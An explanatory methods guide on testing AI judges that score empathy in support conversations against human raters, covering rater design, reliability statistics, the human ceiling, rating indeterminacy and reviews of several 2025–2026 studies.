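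Raters need to check the 200 mostly harmless replies to show what the screen missed. These replies are also the weak point of the estimate, because if the raters had happened to find two harmful ones among them instead of one, the estimated share would have risen to 2.45%.

### Questions and training

Each question should be about something raters can point to in the text, such as "Did the supporter name a feeling that the person had expressed?" If the question is "Was the supporter caring?", raters have to decide for themselves what caring looks like. Recipients are an exception, because they are asked whether they felt understood and don't have to justify their answer from the text.

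The rubric also needs a "not applicable" option for conversations in which the behaviour had no chance to appear. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, asked counselling experts to score how well a counsellor handled a client's reasons for not changing, but the simulated clients had offered little resistance. The single-rater ICC on that question was 0.03, so the experts hardly agreed. A "not applicable" option would at least have separated counsellors who did badly from those who had nothing to respond to.

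Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, so its wording can bias their ratings. Contreras randomly showed raters either a statement or its reverse, so that this tendency would raise some scores and lower others.

The amount of training raters receive varies widely. Contreras gave 151 online raters two practice items with feedback. Kiuchi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which coders of motivational interviewing, a counselling method, trained for 39 to 40 hours and still reached only fair agreement on some questions. They gave their own experts no joint training because they wanted to average separate professional judgments.

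How much to train raters depends on whom they represent. Telling a lay panel what the numbers mean does no harm. Teaching its members which replies deserve a 4 will probably make them agree more, but their ratings will then reflect the trainer's opinion instead of the public's.

Online raters may also use a chatbot to do the rating, in which case the developer is testing one AI against another. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, guarded against this in a study of how people rate language models. Their task pages had a button that was invisible to people but that automated browsers could detect, and their surveys had attention checks. They reviewed every submission before analysing the results and replaced ten participants.

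### What to hide from raters

The same study gives a good reason to hide which system wrote a reply. Its 162 participants each worked with one of six models on three tasks, after reading a page that described the model accurately or passed it off as a stronger or weaker one from the same family. Before starting, participants rated the model's intelligence at an average of 5.46 out of 7 if the page oversold it and 4.79 if the page undersold it. The gap narrowed after they used the model but didn't close, even though the description made no difference to the quality of the finished work, as scored by GPT-5. Morabito and colleagues measured perceived intelligence and usefulness, so the effect on empathy ratings could be larger or smaller, but a company comparing its new chatbot with its old one runs the same risk if raters know which is which.

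Neutral labels work best if they change from one conversation to the next. Kiuchi and colleagues called their three counsellors Moon, Star and Sun, and each kept its name throughout, so an expert who rated several sets could have come to expect a poor session from Moon. Raters can also recognise a system by its style, so it helps to ask them at the end which system they thought they were reading and check whether they guessed better than chance.

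Hiding which AI wrote a reply doesn't mean hiding that an AI wrote it, which raters should know if real users will.

Raters also shouldn't see the AI judge's score. Someone hesitating between 2 and 3 may well choose 3 if they see that the judge gave a 3, and the measured agreement will then partly reflect the judge's influence on the raters.

### Separate scores and unseen conversations

Each rater should work alone. If raters discuss a reply before scoring it, they may adopt the most confident person's view, and the developer can no longer calculate how much they would have agreed on their own.

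The data file needs one row for each combination of rater, conversation and question, because nobody can recover individual scores from an average. Individual scores show whether an average of 3 came from six people who all said 3 or from three who said 1 and three who said 5. They can also reveal that one rater consistently scores a point lower than the rest.

Before anyone starts writing the judge's prompt, the developer should divide the rated conversations into a tuning set and a final test set. Otherwise, the chosen prompt can score well by luck. For example, a developer might try 20 prompts on the same 50 conversations, each of which would correlate with the human scores at 0.50 over the long run. If their luck were independent, the best prompt would be expected to show a correlation of nearly 0.70. Prompts adapted from one another share much of their luck, so the boost from luck would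 be smaller, but only fresh conversations can show how well the chosen prompt really performs.

Any scored examples in the judge's prompt must come from the tuning set. All replies to the same post should go in the same set, because tuning on one exposes the judge to the situation in the others. Once a developer changes the prompt in response to the final test, the test conversations become tuning data.

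### How many raters each conversation needs

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how the reliability of an average rating increases with the number of raters. It starts from the single-rater ICC, the share of the variation in one person's scores that reflects real differences between conversations. The single-rater ICC for Kiuchi and colleagues' experts was 0.20 to 0.26 on four of the five questions, including empathy.

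Taking the midpoint, 0.23, about 23% of the variance in one expert's scores is real and 77% is noise. Averaging over k raters leaves the real part alone and divides the noise by k, so the reliability of the average is

0.23 / (0.23 + 0.77/k)

With five raters, the noise shrinks to 0.154 and the reliability is 0.23/0.384 = 0.60. The formula is usually written in the equivalent form k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC). The last column of the table gives the highest correlation with each average that we could expect from a perfect judge.

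| Raters per conversation | Reliability of their average | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 14 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 31 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

A developer who wants to reach 0.80 needs 14 raters, because 13 fall just short. The experts' ICCs range from 0.20, which would require 16 raters, to 0.26, which would require 12.

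Collecting ratings gets expensive with specialists. If 14 raters read each of 200 conversations, and each reading takes a minute and a half, the 2,800 readings take 70 hours. That costs $840 at the $12 an hour that Kumar and colleagues paid their crowd raters, and $21,000 at the $300 an hour that clinicians received in another study.

The first few raters per item add the most. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, simulated choosing among AI judges. Going from one human rating per item to three improved the choice more than any other change they tested. With a single rating, the decision to allow or block an item differed from the whole rater population's decision 30% of the time. That percentage depends on how they generated the artificial ratings, but relying on one rater per item is risky.

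When the formula gives an absurdly high number of raters, adding raters is usually the wrong fix. On the counselling question with an ICC of 0.03, it would take 130 experts to reach a reliability of 0.80. It would be better to spend the money on finding sessions in which clients actually resist change.

Spearman–Brown also assumes that raters make independent errors. If most of them score long replies too highly, adding more raters won't correct the average. A panel of 14 can therefore be highly reliable even when its raters share the same mistake.

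Comparing whole chatbots is a separate problem from comparing single replies. The 25 models in Contreras's study had a median of 37 human ratings each, yet the reliability of the models' averages was only 0.31 to 0.62, depending on the trait. Enough ratings to separate a good model from a bad one may still be too few to rank 25 models that behave alike.

### The human ceiling

Noise in the reference ratings limits how accurate any judge can appear. A perfect judge would give every conversation the score that thousands of raters would give it on average. It would still seem to make errors when tested against the average of five raters, because the five-rater average contains errors of its own.

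A perfect judge explains all of the real variance in that average and none of the noise, so its squared correlation with the average equals the reliability. The highest correlation a judge can reach, called the human ceiling, is therefore the square root of the reliability, or √0.60 = 0.77 with five raters. Noise in the ratings also lowers kappa, but the square-root rule applies only to correlation.

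A judge that correlates at 0.60 with the five-person average has reached 78% of the maximum possible correlation (0.60/0.77). Dividing by this ceiling is called correcting for attenuation, and it can reverse a comparison. In Contreras's study, AI judges and people correlated at 0.63 on how guarded the models were and at 0.53 on how wordy they were. The human ratings had a reliability of 0.62 for guardedness, which puts the ceiling at 0.79, but only 0.31 for wordiness, which puts it at 0.56. The judges therefore reached about 80% of the ceiling on guardedness and 95% on wordiness.

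The 95% is uncertain. With only 25 models, the interval around the original 0.53 ran from 0.11 to 0.82. The reliability is also an estimate, and if it is too low by chance, the corrected correlation can exceed 1. Papers should report the raw correlation and the reliability alongside any corrected figure.

A typical human rater falls well below the ceiling of 0.77. With a single-rater ICC of 0.23, one person's scores would correlate at about √(0.23 × 0.60) = 0.37 with the average of five others. An AI judge with a correlation of 0.50 would do better than that person but still fall far short of the ceiling.

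The ceiling also affects which raters to use as the standard. In Chi and colleagues' study, the lay raters' ICC on endorsement was 0.08, so the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of about 0.21 and a ceiling near 0.45. Claude's low agreement with the lay raters may partly reflect that noise, and a larger lay panel could remove some of the apparent conflict between lay and expert opinion.

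Even a small panel of human raters can show that an AI judge scores a full point too high on average, because random errors in the human scores largely cancel over a few hundred conversations.

### When two readings are both reasonable

Some disagreement between raters reflects consistent differences in judgment, although we have treated all of it as noise so far. Suppose someone writes that their father has died and that they feel nothing, and the chatbot replies, "Do you want to tell me about him?" One rater sees a kind invitation, and another a question that ignores the numbness. Both have read carefully, and each would probably give the same answer next week.

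Asking raters the same question again after a week or so is a good way to distinguish noise from consistent disagreement. Raters who change their own answers are adding noise. If two raters stick to opposite answers, they probably interpret the reply or the question differently, and adding more raters will only measure the split more precisely.

Most rating tasks hide such cases by making people choose one answer. Suppose ten raters judge whether the reply about the father dismisses the person's feelings. Three think only "yes" is reasonable, three think only "no" is, and four would accept either. If they have to choose, the four give the chatbot the benefit of the doubt and answer "no", so the result is seven "no" and three "yes". If they could tick every answer they found acceptable, both answers would get seven ticks.

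This can lead a developer to select the wrong judge. Suppose a support service wants to hold back any reply that at least half of the raters would accept as dismissive. It should hold this one back, since seven out of ten raters would accept it as dismissive. A judge that answers "yes" in borderline cases would make the right decision, but it would score worse than a judge that answers "no" when tested against the forced answers.

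*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., 2025) examined this problem with 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial language models. Judges selected using forced answers performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using all the answers that raters considered acceptable. The tasks weren't specifically about empathy, but a question such as whether a reply is dismissive leaves the same room for interpretation.

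In the earlier version's simulations, forcing raters to pick one answer usually harmed the choice of AI judge more than ordinary rater error did. Careless human scores lower every judge's agreement with the raters, so the ranking of judges often stays the same. AI judges also have to pick one answer, so a judge that resolves doubtful cases the way people do agrees with them more often, even if it understands the text no better than other judges.

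The earlier version also has a case study on toxic online comments. Its data sort raters' answers into "very toxic", "toxic", and a third group that merges "not toxic" with "hard to say". The data don't show how many raters in the merged group would also have accepted "toxic", so Guerdan and colleagues tried several assumptions. They measured how often each judge agreed with people on whether to allow a comment. When they assumed that 30% of the merged group would also have accepted "toxic", the usual test selected Claude Sonnet 3.5, which matched the human decisions 55% of the time, even though Mistral Small matched them 84% of the time.

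If none of them would have accepted "toxic", however, Sonnet matched the human decisions 61% of the time and Mistral 6%. Under that assumption, Mistral still scored best on a measure based on all acceptable answers. Asking for every acceptable answer captures information that forced choice loses, but some statistics calculated from those answers can still mislead. A developer should also test the judge on the decision it will be used for, such as whether to hold back a reply.

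Raters could mark every score they consider fair on a five-point empathy scale. Suppose three raters would accept 1 or 2 for a reply and three would accept 4 or 5. The average is 3, so a judge that gave a 3 would appear to be exactly right, even though none of the raters would accept that score. The full set of marked scores shows that the reply has two defensible readings. Depending on the purpose, the developer could count a score from either group as correct or compare the spread of the judge's repeated scores with the spread of the human scores.

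Marking every acceptable score takes longer than marking one, so a developer who is short of money can ask for it on only a random part of the sample and see how often raters mark more than one. If they rarely do, single scores will be good enough for the rest. If they often do, the question may need clearer wording, or a "could be either" option with a clear instruction for when to use it. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, one rating per item on a question with such an option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item without it.

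## How closely AI judges have matched human raters of empathy

Kumar and colleagues had experts, lay raters and AI judges rate the same 200 conversations, using all four rubrics described at the start. They posted the study as a preprint in 2025, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in February 2026. According to Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), AI models judged empathy almost as well as the experts and much better than non-experts. The preprint's figures support this for some questions and contradict it for others.

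The researchers took 50 conversations for each rubric. For the three older rubrics, 10 came from the quarter that lay raters had scored highest, 10 from the lowest quarter and 30 from the middle half. A random sample would have contained slightly more conversations from the top and bottom quarters, so the selection probably didn't raise agreement by widening the spread of scores. For Lend an Ear, they chose the 50 at random from a pilot set of 150.

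The rubrics have 21 questions in total. Each expert answered alone, after a brief overview and with no joint training. Crowdworkers supplied the lay ratings, with one rater per conversation on EPITOME, two on Empathetic Dialogues, two to four on Perceived Empathy and two to 11 on Lend an Ear. The researchers averaged the lay ratings when a conversation had more than one rater. The AI judges ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of which newer models have since surpassed. The main results come from Gemini.

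For each question, Kumar and colleagues calculated the quadratic weighted kappa between each pair of experts. They then took the median of the three experts' scores as the reference for the AI judge and the crowd. Across the 21 questions, the median kappa was 0.58 between two experts, 0.60 between the AI judge and the expert median, and 0.33 between the crowd and the expert median. (The preprint's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but the values in its results table have a median of 0.33.)

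The AI judge also tended to do well on the questions where the experts agreed with one another. Its 21 kappas correlated with the experts' own at 0.67, compared with 0.17 for the crowd's. Kumar and colleagues conclude that AI judges are generally reliable where experts are. Some of this correlation is expected, because the experts' median is noisier when they disagree, which lowers any judge's kappa. But noise can't explain all of it, because the crowd's kappas would then have followed the same pattern.

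### Strong and weak questions

The table shows ten of the 21 questions, in order of the AI judge's kappa.

| Question | Rubric | Between two experts | AI judge with expert median | Crowd with expert median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging Elaboration | Lend an Ear | 0.62–0.73 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Explorations | EPITOME | 0.74–0.84 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Emotional Support | Perceived Empathy | 0.59–0.74 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
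| Practical Advice | Perceived Empathy | 0.69–0.81 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Validating Emotions | Lend an Ear | 0.25–0.58 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Interpretations | EPITOME | 0.26–0.62 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Understood | Perceived Empathy | 0.51–0.62 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Empathy | Empathetic Dialogues | 0.51–0.62 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Relevance | Empathetic Dialogues | 0.44–0.58 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Dismissing Emotions | Lend an Ear | 0.35–0.51 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

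The judge did best on behaviour that is explicit in the text. Scoring Encouraging Elaboration means finding questions that invite the person to say more, and scoring Practical Advice means finding suggestions. Experts also agreed well on these.

The AI judge did worst on Empathetic Dialogues, where its kappa was lower than the median expert pair's on all three questions. On the rubric's one broad question about empathy, the experts agreed with one another much better than the judge agreed with them, even though they had no more guidance than the judge. Anyone who replaces a detailed rubric with a single question about empathy is therefore using the judge where this study found it weak.

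Dismissing Emotions is the more worrying failure, because a supporter who brushes off someone's distress can do harm. One supporter in the study wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts called this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. In 48% of the conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the supporter had validated the person's emotions or shown understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way.

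All three models agreed only weakly with the experts on this question. In the preprint's supplement, their kappas with the expert median ranged from 0.11 to 0.14 with the standard prompt and fell to between 0.05 and 0.11 when the models wrote out their reasoning first. Dismissive replies may have been rare, which lowers kappa, but the experts' kappas were at least 0.35 on the same conversations. The kappas don't show whether the models missed the dismissals or detected them but scored them higher or lower than the experts did.

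The supplement also gives reason to doubt the 0.60, because none of the six median kappas in its table reaches that value. Across the 21 questions, the medians with the standard prompt are 0.53 for Gemini, 0.52 for Claude and 0.40 for GPT-4o. With written reasoning, they are 0.48, 0.57 and 0.47. Gemini's values differ from those in the main results, perhaps because one caption in the supplement names an experimental release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the main text names a preview release. If so, kappa was 0.07 lower with one release than with the other. GPT-4o, which had the lowest median with either prompt, was the judge in the group's later experiment with 968 Americans.

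### Why F1 scores misled

Researchers who test AI judges often treat the median expert score as the correct answer and report an F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of the replies a judge labels empathic that really are, with recall, the share of the empathic replies that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On a rating scale, researchers can calculate F1 for each possible score and average the results, or they can split the scale into "low" and "high" and calculate it once. Kumar and colleagues did both and found that F1 could make the same ratings look excellent or poor.

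Calculating F1 for each score gives no credit for near misses. The generous judge in the earlier example, which always scores one point too high, has an F1 of 0 despite a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.71.

The result also depends on the number of possible scores, since exact matches are harder on a longer scale. The experts' own F1 averaged 63.9 out of 100 on EPITOME, which has three possible scores, and 32.0 on Perceived Empathy, which has seven. Their kappas, however, were slightly higher on Perceived Empathy.

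Another problem with splitting the scale is that the F1 score depends on the cutoff. Suppose experts give 49 of 50 replies at least a 2 out of 7. If scores of 2 and above count as empathic, a judge that calls every reply empathic, regardless of its content, has a precision of 0.98, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.99. If only 6 and 7 count, the experts might rate just 10 replies as empathic. A judge that also picks 10 replies and gets five right has an F1 of 0.50.

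In the real ratings, Kumar and colleagues compared one expert with the crowd on whether a reply would make the person feel accepted. F1 ranged from 45 to 94.7 depending on the split, and was 16.4 without one. Every Perceived Empathy question could reach an F1 of 100 with a favourable split, so an F1 reported for a single split may reflect the choice of split more than the quality of the judge.

### Is the judge nearly as good as an expert?

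The AI judge's 0.60 compares its ratings with the median of three experts' ratings, while the experts' 0.58 compares one expert with another. A median is less noisy than a single expert's rating and therefore easier to match, so the judge's slightly higher figure doesn't show that it agrees with experts better than they agree with each other.

A fairer comparison would be with a fourth expert, equally good, whose scores are also tested against the other three. Nobody recruited one, but the Spearman–Brown formula gives an estimate if kappa behaves roughly like a correlation. If single experts agree at 0.58, the reliability of three experts' average is

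3 × 0.58 / (1 + 2 × 0.58) = 0.806

and the fourth expert's expected agreement with that average is

√(0.58 × 0.806) = 0.68

The judge's 0.60 against three experts falls short of this. The judge would reach about 0.51 against one expert (0.58 × 0.60/0.68), below the 0.58 between two experts.

This is only an approximation, because differences in level lower weighted kappa but don't affect a correlation. Kumar and colleagues also used the median instead of the mean, and a median of three removes somewhat less noise. If the experts' errors follow a bell curve, the fourth expert's expected score drops to about 0.66, which is still higher than the judge's. A direct test would compare the judge and each expert in turn with the remaining two experts.

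The same estimate can be made for each question. In the raw figures, the judge equals or beats the median expert pair on 11 of the 21 questions. It equals or beats the hypothetical fourth expert on only six: Encouraging Elaboration, Emotional Support, Validating Emotions, Demonstrating Understanding, Interpretations and Emotional Reactions. On Encouraging Elaboration, the judge reached 0.86, while the fourth expert would be expected to reach 0.77. On Dismissing Emotions, the judge reached 0.17, well below the expected 0.60.

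The correlation for each question is uncertain because it comes from only 50 conversations. At that sample size, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.39 to 0.75. The 21 questions together also provide less evidence than 21 independent questions would, because many of them overlap. For eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions, the experts' answers to the other questions predicted more than 90% of the variation in scores. The medians therefore give a lot of weight to several questions that measure nearly the same thing.

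The experts could also have agreed more closely. Kumar and colleagues call the experts' agreement a conservative lower bound, because communications researchers normally practise together on a rubric until they reach a minimum level of agreement. They cite trained raters who reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 on a different rubric for supportive messages. If experts agreed that well here, the fourth expert's expected score would be about 0.81, although the AI judge would probably also score higher against less noisy expert ratings. The judge also had help, because its prompt included three conversations with expert scores.

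Every supporter in the 200 conversations was human, but developers mostly want to score chatbots. Chi and colleagues' study covers chatbot replies, where the same estimate for a third expert uses two experts instead of three. The better of the study's two newer AI judges on each measure fell short of the third expert's estimated figure on soothing (0.72 against 0.84), came close on reframing (0.71 against 0.75) and apparently did better on endorsing the poster's version of events (0.65 against 0.48). But the experts' agreement on endorsement was so uncertain that the third expert's figure could be as high as 0.71.

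It is therefore fair to say that AI judges do almost as well as experts on questions about visible behaviour. On the other questions, their results in the available evidence range from somewhat worse to much worse.

### Lay raters were lenient, and so were recipients

The AI judge matched the experts more closely than crowdworkers did on 18 of the 21 questions. The three exceptions were Relevance and Fluency in Empathetic Dialogues, and Emotional Reactions in EPITOME, where a single crowdworker per reply reached 0.70 and the judge reached 0.64.

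EPITOME's lay raters, who had up to an hour of training, had an average kappa of 0.53 over its three questions, while the crowds on the other rubrics averaged between 0.23 and 0.35. Training may not explain all of the difference, because EPITOME also has a shorter scale and more concrete questions. Kumar and colleagues conclude that training lay raters doesn't close the gap, because EPITOME's raters still agreed less well with the experts on Explorations than the experts did with one another. But that result covers only one of the three questions, and the results overall don't show that training fails.

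Much of the disagreement between crowdworkers and experts came from the crowdworkers' more lenient scoring. Their average scores were higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21 questions, and the AI judge's scores typically fell between the two. For example, a crowdworker gave full marks to a forum user's reply, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?", but the experts counted it as a weak exploration because it passed the work of support to someone else.

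Kumar and colleagues suggest that lay people may give supporters credit for good intentions, or may fail to recognise highly empathic messages because they rarely write them. Their later experiment in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* weakens the second explanation, because participants reliably identified replies that met the expert criteria as more empathic. People may be able to tell which of two replies is better and still score both too generously.

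The same distinction matters for the comparison with recipients. The people in the Perceived Empathy dataset had used six of the nine questions to rate how replies to their own stories made them feel. The crowd's median kappa with these recipients was 0.33, and the experts' was 0.11. On the face of it, the crowd understood the recipients better than the experts did.

Kumar and colleagues offer another explanation, that both recipients and crowdworkers may have given high scores to be polite. Recipients mostly used 5, 6 and 7 on the seven-point scale. Two groups that score generously will have similar scores even if they disagree about which replies are best.

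This effect can be strong. Suppose recipients rate four replies 5, 6, 6 and 7. A strict expert rates them 2, 3, 3 and 4, which preserves their order. A lay rater gives them 6, 5, 6 and 7, reversing the first two. The expert's quadratic weighted kappa with the recipients is 0.10, while the lay rater's is 0.50. The real gap between 0.11 and 0.33 therefore needn't mean that experts are worse at telling which replies make people feel understood. Correlations would help show whether they are worse at this or only stricter, but the preprint reports only kappas for this comparison.

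The study also doesn't report how well the AI judge matched the recipients, and this can't be inferred from the judge's agreement with the experts. If the judge correlates at 0.60 with the experts and the experts correlate at 0.11 with the recipients, the correlation between judge and recipients could mathematically be anything from −0.73 to 0.86. The study therefore can't support a claim that users feel understood.

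### What a writer feels and what an essay shows

*Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (Hasan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared AI scores with another kind of self-report. People had read a news article about harm to others or to nature, written an essay in response, and rated how strongly they felt six emotions, including sympathy, compassion and tenderness. GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 70B scored the same six emotions from the essays alone.

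Hasan and colleagues treated large differences between the writer's score and the AI's as errors by the writer. With a threshold of 3 points, for example, they would replace a writer's average of 2 out of 7 with the AI's average of 6 before training a smaller model, RoBERTa, to predict empathy from essays. They left the writers' scores in the test set unchanged.

RoBERTa's predictions correlated at 0.648 with writers' self-ratings, and the model did better when trained on the corrected scores than on the originals. So the AI scores contained useful information about what the writers had reported feeling. But the 0.648 measures how well the trained RoBERTa model agreed with the writers, not how well GPT-4 or Llama did.

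The improvement doesn't show that the AI's rating is right when it differs from the writer's own, since people don't always express what they feel. Another reader can't settle the disagreement, because they also see only the emotion expressed in the essay and will probably agree with the AI's rating for that reason. If the goal is to measure empathic communication, the AI's rating might be the better one, but then the writer's self-rating is the wrong reference.

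### Single remarks by therapists

In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge on transcripts of real therapy sessions. The model scored single remarks by therapists on the three EPITOME questions and on whether the remark was a reflection. It was given the client's two previous remarks, and each score was the average of three attempts. Three students with some background in psychology or counselling, trained on the rubric by the researchers, scored 50 remarks for each question.

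The AI judge's ICC with the students ranged from 0.60 to 0.75, and the students' ICC with one another ranged from 0.63 to 0.83. These figures look higher than Kumar and colleagues' kappas partly because Chen and colleagues used a form of ICC that measures the reliability of averaged ratings. For emotional reactions, the students' ICC of 0.63 is the reliability of three students' average rating, and the equivalent for a single student is 0.37.

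Chen and colleagues also report ordinary correlations between the judge and the students. If these correlations use the students' average scores, the method used to make the estimate for a fourth expert can also be used to make one for a fourth student.

| Behaviour | Reliability of three students' average | AI judge's ICC with students | AI judge's correlation with students | Correlation expected of a fourth student |
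|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Interpretations | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Explorations | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Reflections | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

By this measure, the judge did better than another student would be expected to on three of the four behaviours and about as well on explorations. The estimate slightly favours the judge, because scoring consistently higher or lower than others lowers the students' reliability but not the judge's correlation. Chen and colleagues also chose a sample with a balanced mix of labels, which tends to raise agreement.

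Replacing a trained student is a less demanding test than replacing a clinician, and Chen and colleagues warn against reading their results as agreement with clinical experts. They also note that researchers conventionally expect an ICC above 0.75 from a measure that will inform clinical decisions. The ICCs for emotional reactions and reflections are well below that. Both the judge and the students worked from transcripts, so the results don't cover tone of voice.

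In June 2026, Chen and colleagues ran the same prompts on five newer models. The newer models' average ICCs on the three EPITOME questions ranged from 0.77 to 0.84, compared with 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest at 0.84, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.82 and GPT-5.5 at 0.80. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average across everything the study measured, including clients' emotions and rapport, but the lowest of the five on empathy, at 0.77.

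### Judges elsewhere in healthcare

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies published up to February 2026. Most were not about empathy. The AI judges scored diagnoses, clinical notes and answers to medical questions as well as counselling. The thirteen studies that reported correlations between an AI judge and human experts found values from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69.

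The judges tended to do worse on tasks that resemble rating empathy. The lower correlations came mostly from open-ended counselling and from clinical texts that the judges rated on several qualities at once. GPT-4o reached only 0.48 on counselling replies, while GPT-4 reached 0.92 when scoring how well someone gathered information in a simulated clinical examination. A developer of a support chatbot should therefore expect a correlation below the median of 0.69. The highest correlation, 0.94, was for one of five dimensions in a psychosocial safety rubric, so it may overstate the judge's overall agreement with human raters.

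The review also shows how much a result can depend on what researchers count as agreement. In one study, the judge's label matched at least one expert's label 83% of the time, but matched the majority of the experts only 51% of the time. In another, the judge and the experts gave the same label in 80% of cases, yet kappa was 0.59 because one label was much more common than the others.

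## Errors that a good agreement figure can hide

Two AI judges can have the same correlation with human raters but make different errors. One might score every reply too high. Another might rank chatbots correctly but misjudge their individual replies, or give longer replies extra credit. Raising the correlation doesn't necessarily remove any of these errors, so a developer has to check for each one directly.

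### Inflated scores

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) introduces MentalAlign-70k, a dataset that makes inflation easy to see. It contains 1,000 one-turn conversations from counselling datasets, each with ten replies, one from a human and nine from language models. Three experts with psychiatric training scored the replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities without knowing who had written them, and four AI judges scored the same replies. The table gives the results for empathy, which the rubric defines as the warmth, validation and concern a reply expresses.

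| AI judge | Consistency ICC (95% interval) | Absolute ICC | Experts' average | Judge's average | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.91 (0.43–0.96) | 0.47 | 4.05 | 4.69 | 0.64 |
| o4-mini | 0.88 (0.48–0.95) | 0.50 | 3.99 | 4.57 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.84 (0.40–0.92) | 0.38 | 3.99 | 4.70 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 (0.33–0.89) | 0.29 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.82 |

All four judges do well on the consistency ICC and poorly on the absolute ICC, which counts inflation as error. A developer who reported only GPT-4o's consistency ICC of 0.84 would hide that the model scored replies 0.82 too high on average.

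Badawi and colleagues suggest correcting for inflation, and illustrate this with a judge that ranks perfectly but scores everything exactly 0.8 too high. In their measured scores, however, Claude's inflation varied. The experts gave GPT-4o's replies an average of 4.60, so Claude could inflate that average by at most 0.40 before reaching the scale's maximum of 5. Claude's average inflation was 0.64, so it must have inflated other replies by more. Subtracting 0.64 from all of Claude's scores would lower GPT-4o's average to 4.36 or less, at least 0.24 below the experts' average.

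An average inflation near zero can be just as misleading. *EmplifAI* (She, Kanashiro Pereira and colleagues, 2026) had several models each write 100 short Japanese dialogues in which a supporter responds to someone with a chronic illness. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and three crowdworkers scored each dialogue. These are the average scores for general empathy.

| Model that wrote the dialogues | AI judge | Crowdworkers | Difference |
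|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-pro | 5.00 | 4.03 | +0.97 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 4.25 | 4.04 | +0.21 |
| LLM-jp 13B, fine-tuned | 2.47 | 3.27 | −0.80 |
| Swallow 8B, fine-tuned | 2.30 | 3.16 | −0.86 |

The judge exaggerated the gap between strong and weak models, even though the four differences average −0.12, which suggests almost no inflation. Some of the low scores may come from a rule that gave the minimum to any dialogue in the wrong format, but that rule can't explain why the judge put o3-pro 0.75 ahead of the DeepSeek model when the crowdworkers found them equally empathic. The judge was right that both were better than the small models, but it would have misled a developer choosing between the two.

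To find this kind of error, the developer should calculate inflation separately for weak, middling and strong replies. Sorting the replies by the same human scores that serve as the reference creates a false pattern, because when human raters happen to score a reply too low, the AI's score for it will look inflated. It's safer to sort by chatbot, or to sort by half the raters' scores and calculate inflation against the other half's.

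### Right about chatbots, wrong about replies

Each consistency ICC in the MentalAlign-70k table is calculated from only nine averages per rater. Badawi and colleagues averaged the scores for each source of replies over all 1,000 conversations before calculating agreement, to remove the noise of individual conversations. Averaging also hides most of the judge's mistakes about individual replies.

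Suppose that 10% of the variation in scores comes from differences between chatbots and 90% from differences between replies by the same chatbot. A judge gets the first part exactly right, but within any one chatbot its scores have nothing to do with the human ones. On single replies it would correlate with the humans at 0.10. Averaging over 1,000 replies divides the second part by 1,000, from 90 to 0.09, and the correlation becomes

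10 / (10 + 0.09) = 0.99

This judge would be excellent for ranking chatbots and almost useless for choosing the better of two replies from the same chatbot.

Contreras's study of 25 models shows a milder version of this with human raters. Their agreement on single replies had an ICC of 0.18 to 0.43, depending on the trait, lower than the reliability of their averages for whole models, which was 0.31 to 0.62. The correlation of 0.51 between people and AI judges across the five traits was calculated from these model averages and would probably be lower for single replies.

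Badawi and colleagues describe the nine averages in MentalAlign-70k as nine models, but the experts' published averages only add up if each set consists of eight models and the human-written replies. The same arithmetic gives the human-written replies an empathy score of about 2.80, while the lowest model scored 3.62. That one low average accounts for 70% to 76% of the variation among the nine in the experts' scores, depending on the judge. A judge could therefore get much of its consistency ICC just by rating the human-written replies as much less empathetic than the chatbots'.

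This probably also helps explain the wide intervals. Badawi and colleagues calculated them by repeatedly drawing nine averages at random, with replacement, from the original nine, and about 35% of those draws leave out the human-written replies. For GPT-4o, the interval runs from 0.33, which is poor, to 0.89.

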